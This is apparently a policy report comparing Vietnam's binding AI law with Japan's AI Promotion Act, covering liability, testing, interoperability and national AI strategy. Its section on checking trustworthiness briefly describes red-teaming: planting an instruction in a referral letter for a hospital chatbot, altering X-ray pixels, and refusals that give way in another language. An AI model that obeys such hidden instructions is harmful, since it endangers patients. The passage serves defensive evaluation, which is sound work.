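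The rules on compensation may matter even more. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the injured person. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. A patient hurt by a surgical robot would not have to prove that the hospital was careless or work out which of several companies was at fault. The deployer is not liable if the injured person intentionally caused all the damage or, in most cases, if the cause was an event beyond anyone's control. If hackers caused the damage, they are liable, together with any deployer or provider at fault for letting them in.

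### Support for Vietnamese developers

Lawmakers combined these duties with help for companies. Start-ups and smaller firms can get free model files, self-assessment tools and training, as well as help with the cost of conformity assessments. They can also get vouchers for computing power, shared data and Vietnamese language models. A national AI development fund, which can accept the risk that projects fail, is to finance infrastructure, research, companies and training.

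Companies can also apply to test a system in a sandbox. Depending on the case, a provincial government, a ministry or the Ministry of Public Security decides on the application. Approved companies receive a certificate that sets the area, duration, scale and safety conditions of the test, and any legal requirements the company is exempt from. At a press conference reported in Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026), Tran Anh Tu, a deputy director at the science ministry, said that a certificate does not give a company the right to launch the system afterwards. The certificate also does not remove all liability for harm.

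A good test can still save time later, because the authorities may accept its results as part of the conformity assessment or reduce other duties.

### What Vietnam still has to settle

The government issued Decree 142 two months after the law took effect and the list of high-risk systems after four months. The science ministry opened the AI portal on 28 August, almost six months after the law took effect, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). Companies can use the portal to file classifications, report incidents and apply for sandbox tests, and the ministry is to publish assessment results and penalties there.

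The most important missing document is a decree setting fines for breaches of the AI law itself. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins also listed guidance on conducting conformity assessments as still missing. Decision 33 has since specified who must assess each listed system, but assessors also need to know which tests to run and what result counts as a pass. The rule on foreign providers' presence in Vietnam also needs clarifying, especially for Japanese companies that serve Vietnamese customers online.

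### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Much of it took effect on 4 June, and the provisions on a national plan and a new headquarters followed on 1 September. Parliament set no grace period for companies, which had almost nothing to prepare.

The act covers research institutions, local governments, the public, and companies that develop, supply or use AI. It does not distinguish between Japanese and foreign companies. It has no risk classes, conformity assessments, compulsory labels or deadlines for reporting incidents, and it does not ban any use of AI. Under the act, companies should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. They are also legally required to cooperate with measures that national and local governments take under the act, but it sets no penalty for refusing.

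Japan's prime minister heads an AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes all the other ministers. The government must support research, computing facilities and training, and issue guidelines in line with international standards.

Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper development or use of AI has violated people's rights, considers how to respond, and gives companies guidance, advice and information. Officials have suggested that they could publicly name a company in a serious case, but they cannot order a recall or impose a fine under this act.

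Japan's Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, aiming to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The plan promotes wider use of AI, stronger domestic development, Japanese leadership in AI governance, and changes to work and education. It also provides for a larger AI Safety Institute. The Cabinet intends to revise the plan every year for the time being, while Vietnam's government must review its own AI strategy at least every three years.

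### Japan's guidelines for companies

Four days before the Cabinet adopted the plan, the AI Strategic Headquarters issued the general guidelines that the act requires. Companies can find more practical advice in the older AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries published in April 2024 and have since revised. These contain ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability, and give separate advice for developers, providers and businesses that use AI.

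Much of this advice overlaps with what Vietnam's law requires of providers, including assessing risks, keeping records, explaining their systems and letting people intervene. But a Japanese company can skip a measure it considers too expensive or unnecessary. It would still take some legal risk, since a judge in a negligence case could use the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

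In May 2025, Japan's Digital Agency issued guidelines for government use of generative AI, under which each ministry appoints a chief AI officer. Vietnam and Japan are more alike in this respect than in their laws, since both governments set stricter expectations for their own staff.

### Japanese laws that do carry penalties

The AI Promotion Act does not replace Japan's other laws. In October 2024, for example, the Tokyo District Court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man who had used chatbots to help him write malicious software. Prosecutors charged him under an existing Penal Code offence, which applies whether or not a chatbot helped with the programming.

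Japan's AI law has no penalties, but companies must still follow other laws. Under Japan's privacy law, a company that defies an order from the Personal Information Protection Commission faces a fine of up to 100 million yen. The commission warned OpenAI in June 2023 about collecting sensitive personal data without consent. Copyright infringement can lead to prison sentences and large fines. A company that sells AI software for diagnosing disease may need approval under the law on medical devices. The financial regulator can order a bank to correct how it does business.

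Penalties under the privacy law may also grow. In January 2026, the commission outlined a reform that would make it easier to use personal data for some AI development and introduce financial penalties for serious abuse.

Japan's patchwork of laws has gaps. An injured person normally has to prove that someone acted intentionally or carelessly, which is hard if the cause lies inside a neural network. Japan's product liability law makes it easier to claim against a manufacturer, but it covers only physical products, not software sold on its own. A patient could therefore use it to claim for an injury caused by a robot with faulty software, but not for harm caused by a medical chatbot.

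### The two laws side by side

| Matter | Vietnam | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 March 2026, with grace periods to 2027 | Fully since 1 September 2025 |
| Risk classes | Three, chosen by the provider | None |
| Check before use | Conformity assessment for high-risk AI | None under the AI act; some under other laws |
| Labels on AI-made content | Compulsory in many cases | Recommended |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours or five working days | No general duty to report |
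| State powers after harm | Suspension, recall, reassessment | Investigation, guidance, advice |
| Fines | Provided for; no general decree on the AI law yet | None in the AI act; some in other laws |
| Compensation | Deployer of high-risk AI pays even if it followed the rules | Victim normally has to prove fault |

A Hanoi bank that let AI decide on small loans without a credit officer would be using a high-risk system under Vietnam's law. It would need a classification, a conformity assessment and a way for staff to intervene, but would have until September 2027 if the system was already running before the list took effect. An Osaka bank using AI in the same way would have none of these duties under Japan's AI Promotion Act. It would still have to obey privacy and banking law, and its regulator could question it about the system at any time.

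If both systems wrongly rejected people from one neighbourhood, a rejected applicant in Hanoi could demand compensation without proving that the bank was at fault. An applicant in Osaka would find it harder to claim compensation. In both cities, applicants would first have to discover the error, and neither law guarantees that they would.

### The case for Vietnam's law

Vietnam's Minister of Science and Technology, Vu Hai Quan, gave the government's view to Asia-Pacific ministers in July 2026: "Laws should not be barriers, but rather a solid foundation for development." *Minister Vu Hai Quan* (2026), in the Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology, also reports that he met Japan's vice-minister Imagawa Takuo at the same event to promote cooperation on AI. His ministry's version of the speech, *Viet Nam shapes a clear artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), lists good law first among the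 three pillars of the country's AI strategy, before talent and infrastructure.

The idea is that companies invest more readily when they know the rules. A hospital that buys a surgical robot knows which documents to ask for, its supplier knows what to prepare, and patients know who must pay if the robot injures them. A legal requirement protects patients, and it also protects careful suppliers, who under voluntary guidance might lose contracts to cheaper competitors that had skipped the tests.

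Nguyen Manh Hung, science minister when the law passed, put more weight on protection. He described AI as a support tool and insisted that people must keep final responsibility in critical social matters, according to VietnamPlus. Jeannie Marie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, also saw protection as the law's strength. At a workshop in Hanoi in December 2025, she contrasted Australia's flexible guidance with Vietnam's "concrete legal obligations", according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Human-centred governance seen as key to AI development* (2025).

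The law did not give companies legal certainty when it took effect. Baker McKenzie found many discrepancies and vague points in it. A company launching a medium-risk chatbot in June 2026 had to notify the ministry through a portal that did not exist, and Tilleke & Gibbins knew of no formal alternative. Until about the start of July, companies also had no final list of high-risk systems. The law's quick passage was probably part of the reason. Ho Duc Thang, then head of the science ministry's digital technology institute, told the December workshop that it was one of the fastest-passed laws in Vietnam's history.

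Thang responded to the wider fear of overregulation by saying that the law prioritizes development, through computing vouchers and free infrastructure for smaller companies. Officials also point to the law's reliance on self-assessment followed by later checks. Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* presents this as a balance between control and innovation. The grace periods also gave companies with existing systems time to wait for the details. Under Decision 33, even a listed system launched within six months of 15 August 2026 has until 1 March 2027 to comply.

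This answers the complaint about delays fairly well, but it also delays protection, since the duties for most older systems begin only in March or September 2027. Self-assessment has a weakness too, because a provider saves money by choosing a lower risk class. Officials can correct a false classification, but they would need enough trained inspectors to notice it. Vietnam wrote detailed rules quickly in the first nine months, but its ability to enforce them is still untested.

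### The case for Japan's law

Defenders of Japan's law start from the country's low use of AI. In a survey for the communications ministry, only about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI in the 2024 financial year, compared with about 69% in the United States and 81% in China. If the main danger is that Japan falls behind, a law that makes companies more hesitant could do harm even if its rules are all sensible.

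They also argue that the state should use existing laws first. In February 2025, the government's expert panel on AI rules recommended limiting new regulation to risks that companies' voluntary efforts and existing laws cannot deal with. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and a medical regulator knows more about diagnosis than a general AI office would. Relying on existing laws also avoids writing a definition of "high-risk" that soon becomes outdated.

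The other advantage of Japan's law is speed. Japan had a headquarters, general guidelines and a Basic Plan less than seven months after parliament passed the act. Officials can revise the guidelines without asking parliament, for instance when AI agents create new problems. Vietnam has some of the same flexibility, because its prime minister can change the list of high-risk systems without a new law. Japan was faster partly because it had less to settle, since it did not have to decide which robots need an outside assessor or build a portal for thousands of notices.

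The main objection is that guidance works best on companies that already want to behave well. Japan had an early test in January 2026, after people around the world used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The government asked X to improve its safeguards. Onoda Kimi, the minister responsible for AI policy, said the government would consider further steps, including legal ones, if the company did not.

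X restricted the tool, but it is impossible to tell how much Japan's request contributed, because British and European regulators were also pursuing the company and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Defenders of Japan's approach could count the restriction as a success for persuasion, but Japan benefited from other governments' stronger powers. Those powers would not help with a Japanese service that foreign regulators had no reason to investigate.

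While preparing the act, Japan's government cited an international survey in which only 13% of respondents in Japan thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use. If people avoid AI because they do not trust it, some binding rules might increase its use.

The government can reply that the act is a beginning, since it has to review how the act is working and can propose stricter rules if persuasion fails. Japan also has not rejected binding rules in principle. In February 2025 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as the communications ministry noted in its slides on the G7 process. Countries that ratify the convention must adopt measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks to those values. Signing does not create that duty, but ratification would require Japan to show that its guidelines and existing laws are enough,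 or to add to them.

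## Making two sets of rules work together

Interoperability is the degree to which work done to satisfy one country's AI rules also counts under another's. When it is high, a company from Osaka can sell in Hanoi without preparing a second set of documents or repeating a test, and Vietnamese officials can spend their time on problems Japanese officials have not already examined.

### Four degrees of interoperability

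Speakers at the Internet Governance Forum in December 2024 wanted to balance regional differences with a global approach, according to Digital Watch's *WS #97 Interoperability of AI Governance* (2024). Nearly every government could agree to that, partly because "interoperability" covers very different arrangements.

| Degree | What governments do | What a company saves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
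| Shared vocabulary | Use the same terms for the same things | Some confusion, but no paperwork | The ASEAN-Japan statement of January 2026 |
| Matching documents | Publish a comparison of which requirement in one text corresponds to which in the other | Part of the writing | The 2024 comparison of Japan's business guidelines with an American framework for AI risk |
| Accepted test results | Recognise tests by approved bodies in the other country | The second test | The agreement between Japan and the EU on radio equipment and some other products, in force since 2002 |
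| Identical rules | Apply the same law | Nearly all duplicate work | The EU's AI Act in its member countries |

Vietnam and Japan have aimed for a shared vocabulary and matching documents. The January statement gave them common terms but did not define them, and the work plan includes comparing the Code of Conduct with ASEAN's guide. Neither ministry's summary of the May 2026 memorandum mentions accepting the other country's test results.

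The planned comparison is also limited because the Code of Conduct and the ASEAN guide are both voluntary. Even if the two matched perfectly, an Osaka company could not learn from the comparison how to comply with Vietnam's AI law. A comparison of Japan's business guidelines with that law would be more useful to the company.

Matching principles is fairly easy. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) analysed AI regulation in the G7 countries and found it highly interoperable with the Code of Conduct. But those countries wrote the code, so a good fit was likely, and the finding does not extend to Vietnam. People who have to apply the rules need more detail. Many maps already link the best-known AI frameworks, but practitioners still have difficulties, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025). Experts at the Tokyo centre proposed a "dynamic" map, presumably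 one they would update as the frameworks change.

Vietnam has taken some steps on its own. Under Decree 142, providers can base the technical documents in their classification files on equivalent international standards, as Tilleke & Gibbins note, so a Japanese company may not have to prepare them from scratch. In November 2025 Vietnam also had a draft circular on recognising foreign conformity assessment results, either mutually or unilaterally, according to Product Compliance Institute's *Vietnam* (2025). The draft covers products in general, but it could matter for AI because Article 13 of the AI law applies the ordinary law on standards wherever AI standards exist. This connection is inferred from the two texts, and Vietnam has announced no such recognition arrangement with Japan.

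ASEAN has a more ambitious plan. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the region's planned digital trade agreement as the first trade pact to require shared AI testbeds (facilities for trying out systems) and common safeguards for "high-impact" models. If that part of the agreement works as intended, Vietnam could be sharing test facilities with Singapore and Thailand before it accepts any test results from Japan.

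### The Friends Group's study

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group says that volunteers in the group study of interoperability it planned in March 2026 are to compare the Hiroshima AI Process with their own governance frameworks, or any two frameworks with each other. The Japanese summary, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, specifically names the Reporting Framework as the text to compare with national frameworks.

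Singapore and Japan are to compare the Code of Conduct with the ASEAN guide in an ASEAN working group that Singapore chairs. Fayston Preparatory School is to compare the Reporting Framework with how schools govern themselves and obtain accreditation, to find out where an institution would have to report the same thing twice. The school planned a working paper for 2026.

The action plan runs until March 2027, and neither project seems to have produced a public result by early December 2026. Vietnam could still volunteer. It would be an unusually useful participant because it has a binding AI law with detailed duties to compare, while many members have only guidelines.

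### How to check a claim that a system is trustworthy

Governments can accept each other's results only if they know what kind of check produced them. Four kinds are common, and each is used to find out something different.

An evaluation measures how a system performs on a set task. For example, to evaluate a tool that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays, testers run it on images for which doctors already know the diagnosis. They then calculate its sensitivity, which is the share of patients with cancer whom it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of patients without cancer whom it does not flag.

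Suppose the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If 1% of 10,000 patients have cancer, the tool flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only about 8% of the patients it flags have cancer. In a specialist hospital where 5% of patients have cancer, it flags 450 sick and 950 healthy patients out of 10,000, and the share rises to about 32%. In general, the share is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)), where *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *p* is the proportion of patients who are sick.

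The same tool, with the same test results, can therefore be much more useful in one hospital than in another. The test results may also differ between hospitals. Tuberculosis is far more common in Vietnam than in Japan, and the scars it leaves on the lungs can look like tumours. A tool trained and tested on Japanese patients might raise more false alarms in Hanoi.

Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) describes it as a way for developers and providers to assess their safeguards from an attacker's point of view. A red team might hide an instruction in a referral letter to see whether a hospital's chatbot follows it, or change a few pixels in an X-ray to see whether a diagnostic tool fails to detect a tumour. This can reveal dangers that an ordinary evaluation misses. But a red team may find nothing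 because it lacked time or skill.

A management standard covers the organisation that builds or runs the system. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A company that follows it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems, and an outside body can certify that it does so. Certification does not cover how often the company's products are wrong, so a well-organised company can be certified and still sell a poor image reader.

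In an outside audit, someone independent of the company examines its evidence. The audit's value depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor who reads only the company's policies can confirm that they exist, while one who can run the system on new images can check the accuracy figures. The audit's value also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, since a company that does both can look for one that is easy to satisfy.

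### Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan's government set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, inside a public agency for information technology. The institute publishes methods and does some testing, but it does not license or ban products.

Its main text for companies is Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). The institute defines AI safety broadly, to include fairness, privacy, security and transparency as well as the avoidance of harm, and turns this into ten subjects to evaluate:

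- harmful output;
- false information and manipulation;
- fairness and inclusion;
- high-risk and unintended uses;
- privacy;
- security;
- explainability;
- robustness, or whether the system stays stable when it receives unexpected input;
- data quality;
- verifiability, or whether people can check the system afterwards.

The institute gives sample questions under each subject. In March 2025 it added some for models that handle images as well as text. One is whether a model still avoids harmful output when a picture and a sentence are harmless separately but disturbing together. Another is whether a model refuses when a user uploads a photograph of a face and asks for the person's name and address. A tester who asks an image generator for pictures of engineers should also check whether it produces only men.

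The institute expects the manager responsible for developing or providing a system to be its main evaluator, though a company can also hire an outside organisation. It recommends technical tests, including red-teaming, and a review of how the company manages safety. Each company still has to decide how good an answer must be before it releases the product, so two Japanese companies could both follow the guide and set different thresholds.

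The guide already connects different countries' rules a little, because the institute drew on American, British and Singaporean publications as well as Japan's business guidelines. A company that uses the guide will find many of the same ideas when it sells in Singapore.

For the 2025 revision of the red-teaming guide, the institute also showed how its advice works in practice by attacking a real system that looks up documents before a language model writes an answer. It published the procedure and the documents it produced during the test. This example is probably more useful than a list of principles to a Vietnamese company without its own red team.

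Many AI systems that read medical images do not use a language model. In its summary of the red-teaming guide, the institute separates systems that contain a large language model from conventional AI. Its questions about data quality and robustness suit an X-ray tool well, but those about harmful text are mostly irrelevant. An evaluator would also need medical methods.

Language is another limit on sharing results. In 2025, safety institutes from several countries, including Japan, jointly tested two models in ten languages, which included Japanese but not Vietnamese. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in Japanese may comply with the same request in Vietnamese, so the two countries would gain more from a joint test in Vietnamese than from sharing Japanese scores.

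### Who does this work in Vietnam

Vietnam seems to have no single counterpart to the Japanese institute. The National Institute for Digital Technologies and Digital Transformation, which spoke for Vietnam at the October workshop, has the most similar position within government. The workshop reports describe its policy discussions but not any tests it has run.

Vietnam's AI law assigns the formal checking of high-risk systems to conformity assessment organisations. Article 13 requires these organisations to be independent and technically capable, and requires the authorities to supervise them periodically, according to the translation in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)*. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) says it was unclear in May 2026 which organisations were officially licensed to do this work.

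Ministries also set safety requirements for AI in their own fields, so the health ministry plays a large role in medical AI. In January 2026 it launched a national network meant to bring AI support to more than 3,300 local health stations, as Tuoi Tre News reported in *Vietnam launches responsible medical AI network* (2026). A network that large could also collect reports of AI mistakes, which would be useful to both Japanese and Vietnamese suppliers.

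The two countries therefore have different things to offer each other. Vietnam has a general legal check of AI before use, but in June it still had no guidance on how assessors should carry it out. Japan has no such check but has published methods, and Vietnamese assessors could borrow from its guide. Comparing the guide's headings with Article 14 of Vietnam's law gives an idea of how much it would help them. Neither government has published such a comparison, so this report infers the fit from the texts.

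| Duty of a provider of high-risk AI in Vietnam | Closest subject in the Japanese guide | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control the quality of training, testing and operating data | Data quality | Close |
| Keep technical files and logs | Verifiability | Close |
| Explain the system's purpose and workings | Explainability | Partial, since the guide is more concerned with the reasons for particular outputs |
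| Let people supervise and step in | High-risk and unintended uses | Partial |
| Have a contact point in Vietnam, if the provider is foreign | None | None |

### What FPT and VNPT say about their own systems

FPT and VNPT AI both spoke at the October workshop about turning governance into working products. Their published material on medical AI is self-reported and mainly describes what the technology can do.

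FPT Software announced that FPT had signed a memorandum with Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the Japanese company Konica Minolta. The three partners want to explore combining AI with dynamic digital radiography, a kind of X-ray that records movement. FPT expects this to improve public health and reduce the workload of medical staff. The partnership is at an early stage, and these aims are not evidence of how FPT controls its systems.

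VNPT's *How AI Solutions Re-Engineered Lesion Detection in Endoscopy and Imaging* reports sensitivity from 16% to 100%, specificity from 87% to 95.5%, and working time shortened by 20% to 50%. It also reports independent verification.

At the lowest sensitivity, 16%, a tool misses 84 of every 100 cases it should find. A range this wide presumably covers tasks of very different difficulty, so a hospital would need the figure for the disease it is looking for. A tool with low sensitivity may still help by finding a few extra cases if a doctor examines every image anyway, but patients could die if the hospital uses it to decide which images a doctor can skip.

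That decision is about governance, so accuracy figures cannot settle it. A hospital buying from either company would want to know who can withdraw a tool, who investigates its mistakes, and whether the company tests every update before installing it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would give some assurance that the company has procedures for this, but records of how it handled an actual failure would give more.

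### A Japanese image reader in a Hanoi hospital

In January 2026 Hayashi, then Japan's communications minister, visited a Vietnamese hospital that was running a demonstration project on AI-assisted medical imaging, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry did not name the hospital or the supplier. Vietnam Investment Review's *Hanoi to pilot AI at three hospitals* (2026) reported that Hanoi was planning its own AI pilots at three hospitals from March, and that one hospital's director expected to begin with X-rays and other scans.

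Suppose an Osaka company wants to supply such a hospital with a tool that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. A radiologist looks at every image and makes the diagnosis. Under Vietnam's AI law, the company is both developer and provider, the hospital is the deployer, the radiologist is a user and the patient is an "affected person".

The company starts with the rules at home. Japan's AI Promotion Act has no risk classes, so it does not assign one to the tool. Japan's law on medical devices has covered stand-alone software since 2014, and the tool would almost certainly count as a device because it helps doctors find tumours. To sell it in Japan, the company would need official approval or certification, with evidence that it works. A tool made only for export might not have gone through this process, so the hospital should ask whether it has.

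Next, the company classifies the tool under Vietnam's AI law. Decree 142 bases the high-risk class on the prime minister's list, whose health entries cover only machines that treat patients, so the tool is probably not high-risk. It is probably not medium-risk either, because the radiologist knows that the marks come from AI. The tool is therefore probably low-risk, even though it could miss a cancer.

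This conclusion is an inference from the legal texts and is open to challenge. Article 9 of the law defines high-risk systems as those that can cause significant damage to life or health, which seems to describe the tool quite well. Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?* that the provider is legally responsible for the accuracy of its classification. A cautious company would ask the science ministry for guidance and keep the reply.

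Small changes to the product could also change its class. If the tool sent its findings straight to patients who believed a doctor had written them, it would probably be medium-risk. If it controlled a radiotherapy machine and adjusted the treatment without staff confirming each change, it would probably be high-risk, judging by Rahmat Lim & Partners' summary of the list. The company would then need a conformity assessment and a contact point in Vietnam.

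Vietnam's medical device rules apply separately. They sort devices into four classes, A to D, and the health ministry would probably put diagnostic software in B or C. A 2021 decree provides a faster approval route for some products that certain foreign regulators, including Japan's, have approved. If the tool qualifies, this route would save the company more time than anything the two governments have agreed on AI. The company would have to confirm that the route is still open and covers its software.

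The company can now work out what to prepare. The entries below are also inferences, and officials could take a different view.

| Item | Japan | Vietnam | Can the company reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of the tool's accuracy | Needed for device approval | Probably needed for device registration | Largely, but it does not replace a local test |
| Evidence of quality management for medical devices | Needed | Needed | Largely, since both countries build on the same international standard |
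| AI classification file | None | Only for medium or high risk | Japanese technical documents could supply much of it |
| Conformity assessment under the AI law | None | Only for high risk | Unclear, as no agreement covers it |
| Red-team report | Voluntary | Not specifically required | Yes, for the same version of the tool |
| Assessment of personal data use | Depends on the data | Probably needed for patients' images | Little, because the law and the patients differ |
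| Instructions for staff | In Japanese | In Vietnamese | After translation, and a check that staff understand them |

The hospital then has to test the tool itself. Article 6 of the AI law calls for patient safety and "reliability under practical use conditions" in healthcare, whatever the tool's risk class. The hospital could run the tool on a few thousand old X-rays from its own machines and compare the results with confirmed diagnoses. The sample should include patients with tuberculosis scars and enough patients with cancer to give a meaningful sensitivity figure.

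If the results are good, the hospital can let radiologists use the tool on new patients. It should record how often they reject the tool's marks and check some of the images the tool left unmarked. After months of using a tool that is usually reliable, doctors in Hanoi may stop looking carefully at unmarked images, and an accuracy study in Osaka could not detect that.

The Osaka company might also be able to file a Hiroshima report. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the scheme as being for advanced AI systems, and a narrow image reader may not count as one. A report could help the hospital choose between two suppliers with similar accuracy, but it would not replace any item in the table. Neither country's law gives a company credit for filing one.

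The biggest potential savings in this example come from device rules, which the health authorities in both countries control, so Japan's communications ministry and Vietnam's science ministry cannot agree on their own to accept each other's medical tests. The two ministries could bring the health authorities to the next workshop and work through one real product, perhaps the tool in the hospital that Hayashi visited.

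### The risk of sharing weak tests

Shared tests can spread weak standards. If Vietnam accepted a Japanese test that missed a serious fault in a medical AI product, the fault would reach patients in both countries, and Vietnamese officials would have less reason to look for it. Companies would also take their products to whichever approved assessor was easiest to satisfy. Once many businesses had built their procedures around a test, they would resist a harder one.

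An AI management certificate could mislead buyers, as has happened with medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German body certified its quality system. The certifier had checked the company's procedures and documents but had not tested the silicone. Other European countries accepted the certificate, and the company also sold its implants outside Europe. Hundreds of thousands of women had received them by 2010, when France withdrew them from sale.

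Supporters of common frameworks reply that many countries would otherwise have a poor test of their own, or none. The World Economic Forum (2025) presents the Hiroshima AI Process as a flexible path for countries still building AI institutions, letting them adopt shared principles before they pass formal rules. Vietnam already has a binding law, so this argument only partly applies to it. But the country lacks experienced assessors, and new ones would learn faster from Japanese methods and test records than by starting alone. A shared test also has more users who might notice its flaws, though this helps only if they tell each other.

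The risk is greatest when one country accepts another's test results without seeing the evidence. The two governments could begin by sharing methods, test data and reports of failures, which is much less risky because Vietnamese assessors can repeat a test and disagree with the result. If the governments later accept each other's results, they could limit this to the parts of a test that do not depend on local patients or language, and keep the right to stop as soon as either side finds a fault.

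## Strategic autonomy and why each side wants the other

A country that accepts another's test results relies on that country to some extent. Vietnam's government wants to learn from as many partners as possible without relying too much on any one of them, and Dang Chien Cong spoke at the October workshop about how it could do so. Japan has its own reasons for helping, and some fit Vietnam's aims better than others.

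### Autonomy, self-sufficiency and neutrality

A country has strategic autonomy if no single foreign government or supplier can force its decisions by threatening to withhold something. It can still import a great deal, as long as it could replace any one supplier at a bearable cost. Strategic autonomy is therefore different from self-sufficiency, which means making what the country needs at home, and from neutrality, which means staying out of other countries' wars and joining no military alliance.

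A country that buys gas from five sellers and stores enough for three months has a good deal of autonomy, though it is far from self-sufficient. Switzerland is neutral but depends heavily on trade with its neighbours. Japan has a military alliance with the United States and tries to keep its supply chains from depending on any one country.

Vietnam does not join military alliances, but it has its highest level of partnership with more than ten countries, including China, the United States and Japan. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Takaichi told her Vietnamese counterpart in May 2026 that Japan attached great importance to ties with a country pursuing "strategic autonomy" and "international integration". She also called for cooperation to make both countries more autonomous and resilient.

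Vietnamese writers also use a stricter term, AI sovereignty. In *National artificial intelligence sovereignty*, Tran (2026) defines it as the ability to understand, assemble and develop AI systems while keeping control over them. Tran, who teaches at the Communist Party's main political academy, argues that a country cannot have this sovereignty while relying on foreign computing power, and that storing data at home is merely symbolic if foreign models and machines process it. Báo Đầu tư's *AI có chủ quyền* (2026) is just as strict, extending sovereignty to the whole chain from computing and data to models, engineers and operations.

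No country meets that standard. American companies design the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, with machines from the Netherlands and materials from Japan. Vu Hai Quan describes autonomy as having enough capacity to cooperate as an equal, which is a more realistic goal but harder to measure.

### Vietnam's national AI strategy

Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed the National AI Strategy on 28 August 2026, according to the State Bank of Vietnam (2026). It replaced a January 2021 strategy that aimed to put Vietnam among the top four ASEAN countries and the top 50 in the world (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam looks to become AI hub in ASEAN by 2030*). The government now aims for the top three in Southeast Asia by 2030 and the top ten in Asia by 2045.

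Under its new AI strategy, Vietnam is to pursue autonomy by diversifying its partners, technologies and supply chains, and by using international cooperation to strengthen its own capabilities, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Chiến lược AI mới* (2026). Before the strategy, in September 2025, the science ministry's guiding principle for AI already listed "autonomous" next to "cooperative" (Tilleke & Gibbins, 2025).

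Vietnam's National AI Strategy has nine pillars, including skills, data and models, computing infrastructure, and safe and trustworthy governance. *Gov't approves National AI Strategy* (Kim Loan, 2026) also lists planned cooperation programmes with developed countries and exchanges of researchers and engineers with leading AI centres. VNA's *Vietnam targets top-three ASEAN ranking in AI by 2030* (2026) gives most of the numerical targets.

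| Area | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Models | At least eight Vietnamese-language models, of four different sizes, and a platform for evaluating such models |
| Computing | A national platform for coordinating AI computing capacity |
| Business | At least ten Vietnamese AI brands; exports of about 5 billion dollars; an AI economy worth about 6% of GDP |
| Specialists | 10,000 highly qualified AI professionals and 50,000 graduates who can apply AI |
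| Wider workforce | 500,000 workers trained to operate AI and 10 million with basic skills |
| Government | All civil servants using AI every week; data and AI supporting 60% of administrative decisions |
| Investment | 1% to 1.5% of GDP a year |

Few of these targets measure autonomy. Vietnam could meet its target of eight language models by adapting one foreign model eight times, and all eight would share that model's weaknesses. The targets for government use could reduce autonomy. Once data and AI support most administrative decisions, losing access to a foreign service would do much more damage than today. A target for how quickly an agency could change its supplier would fit the government's aim better.

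The investment target is ambitious. Vietnam's economy is worth roughly 500 billion dollars a year, so 1% to 1.5% of that would be 5 to 7.5 billion dollars. According to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam commits 3% budget to turbocharge AI and data economy* (2026), ministries must also reserve at least 3% of annual state budget spending for digital transformation. That spending includes much more than AI.

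### Home-grown models, computing and data

Báo Đầu tư's *Định hình lối đi riêng trong cuộc đua AI* (2026) describes Vietnam as choosing to build its own capacity in technology, data and infrastructure rather than race to match the world's largest models. According to VietnamPlus, VNPT's nearly 200 Vietnamese and foreign experts have developed more than 100 specialised models that serve around 40 million users. VNPT also plans a Vietnamese-language model with up to 100 billion parameters.

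Training such a model would take roughly 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. This estimate comes from the formula 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for a model of this size. A thousand H100 chips, which the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, could do the training in about five weeks if they ran at 40% of their rated speed.

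A large Vietnamese company could afford that. Finding the text is harder. CulturaX, a public collection of cleaned web text from 2023, has about 2.8 trillion tokens of English and only about 55 billion of Vietnamese. VNPT would have to add a great deal of text in other languages or find Vietnamese text that is not on the public web. It could instead continue training someone else's model in Vietnamese, which would take the same thousand chips about a day with 55 billion tokens. This is the main reason a "Vietnamese" model may well be built on a foreign one.

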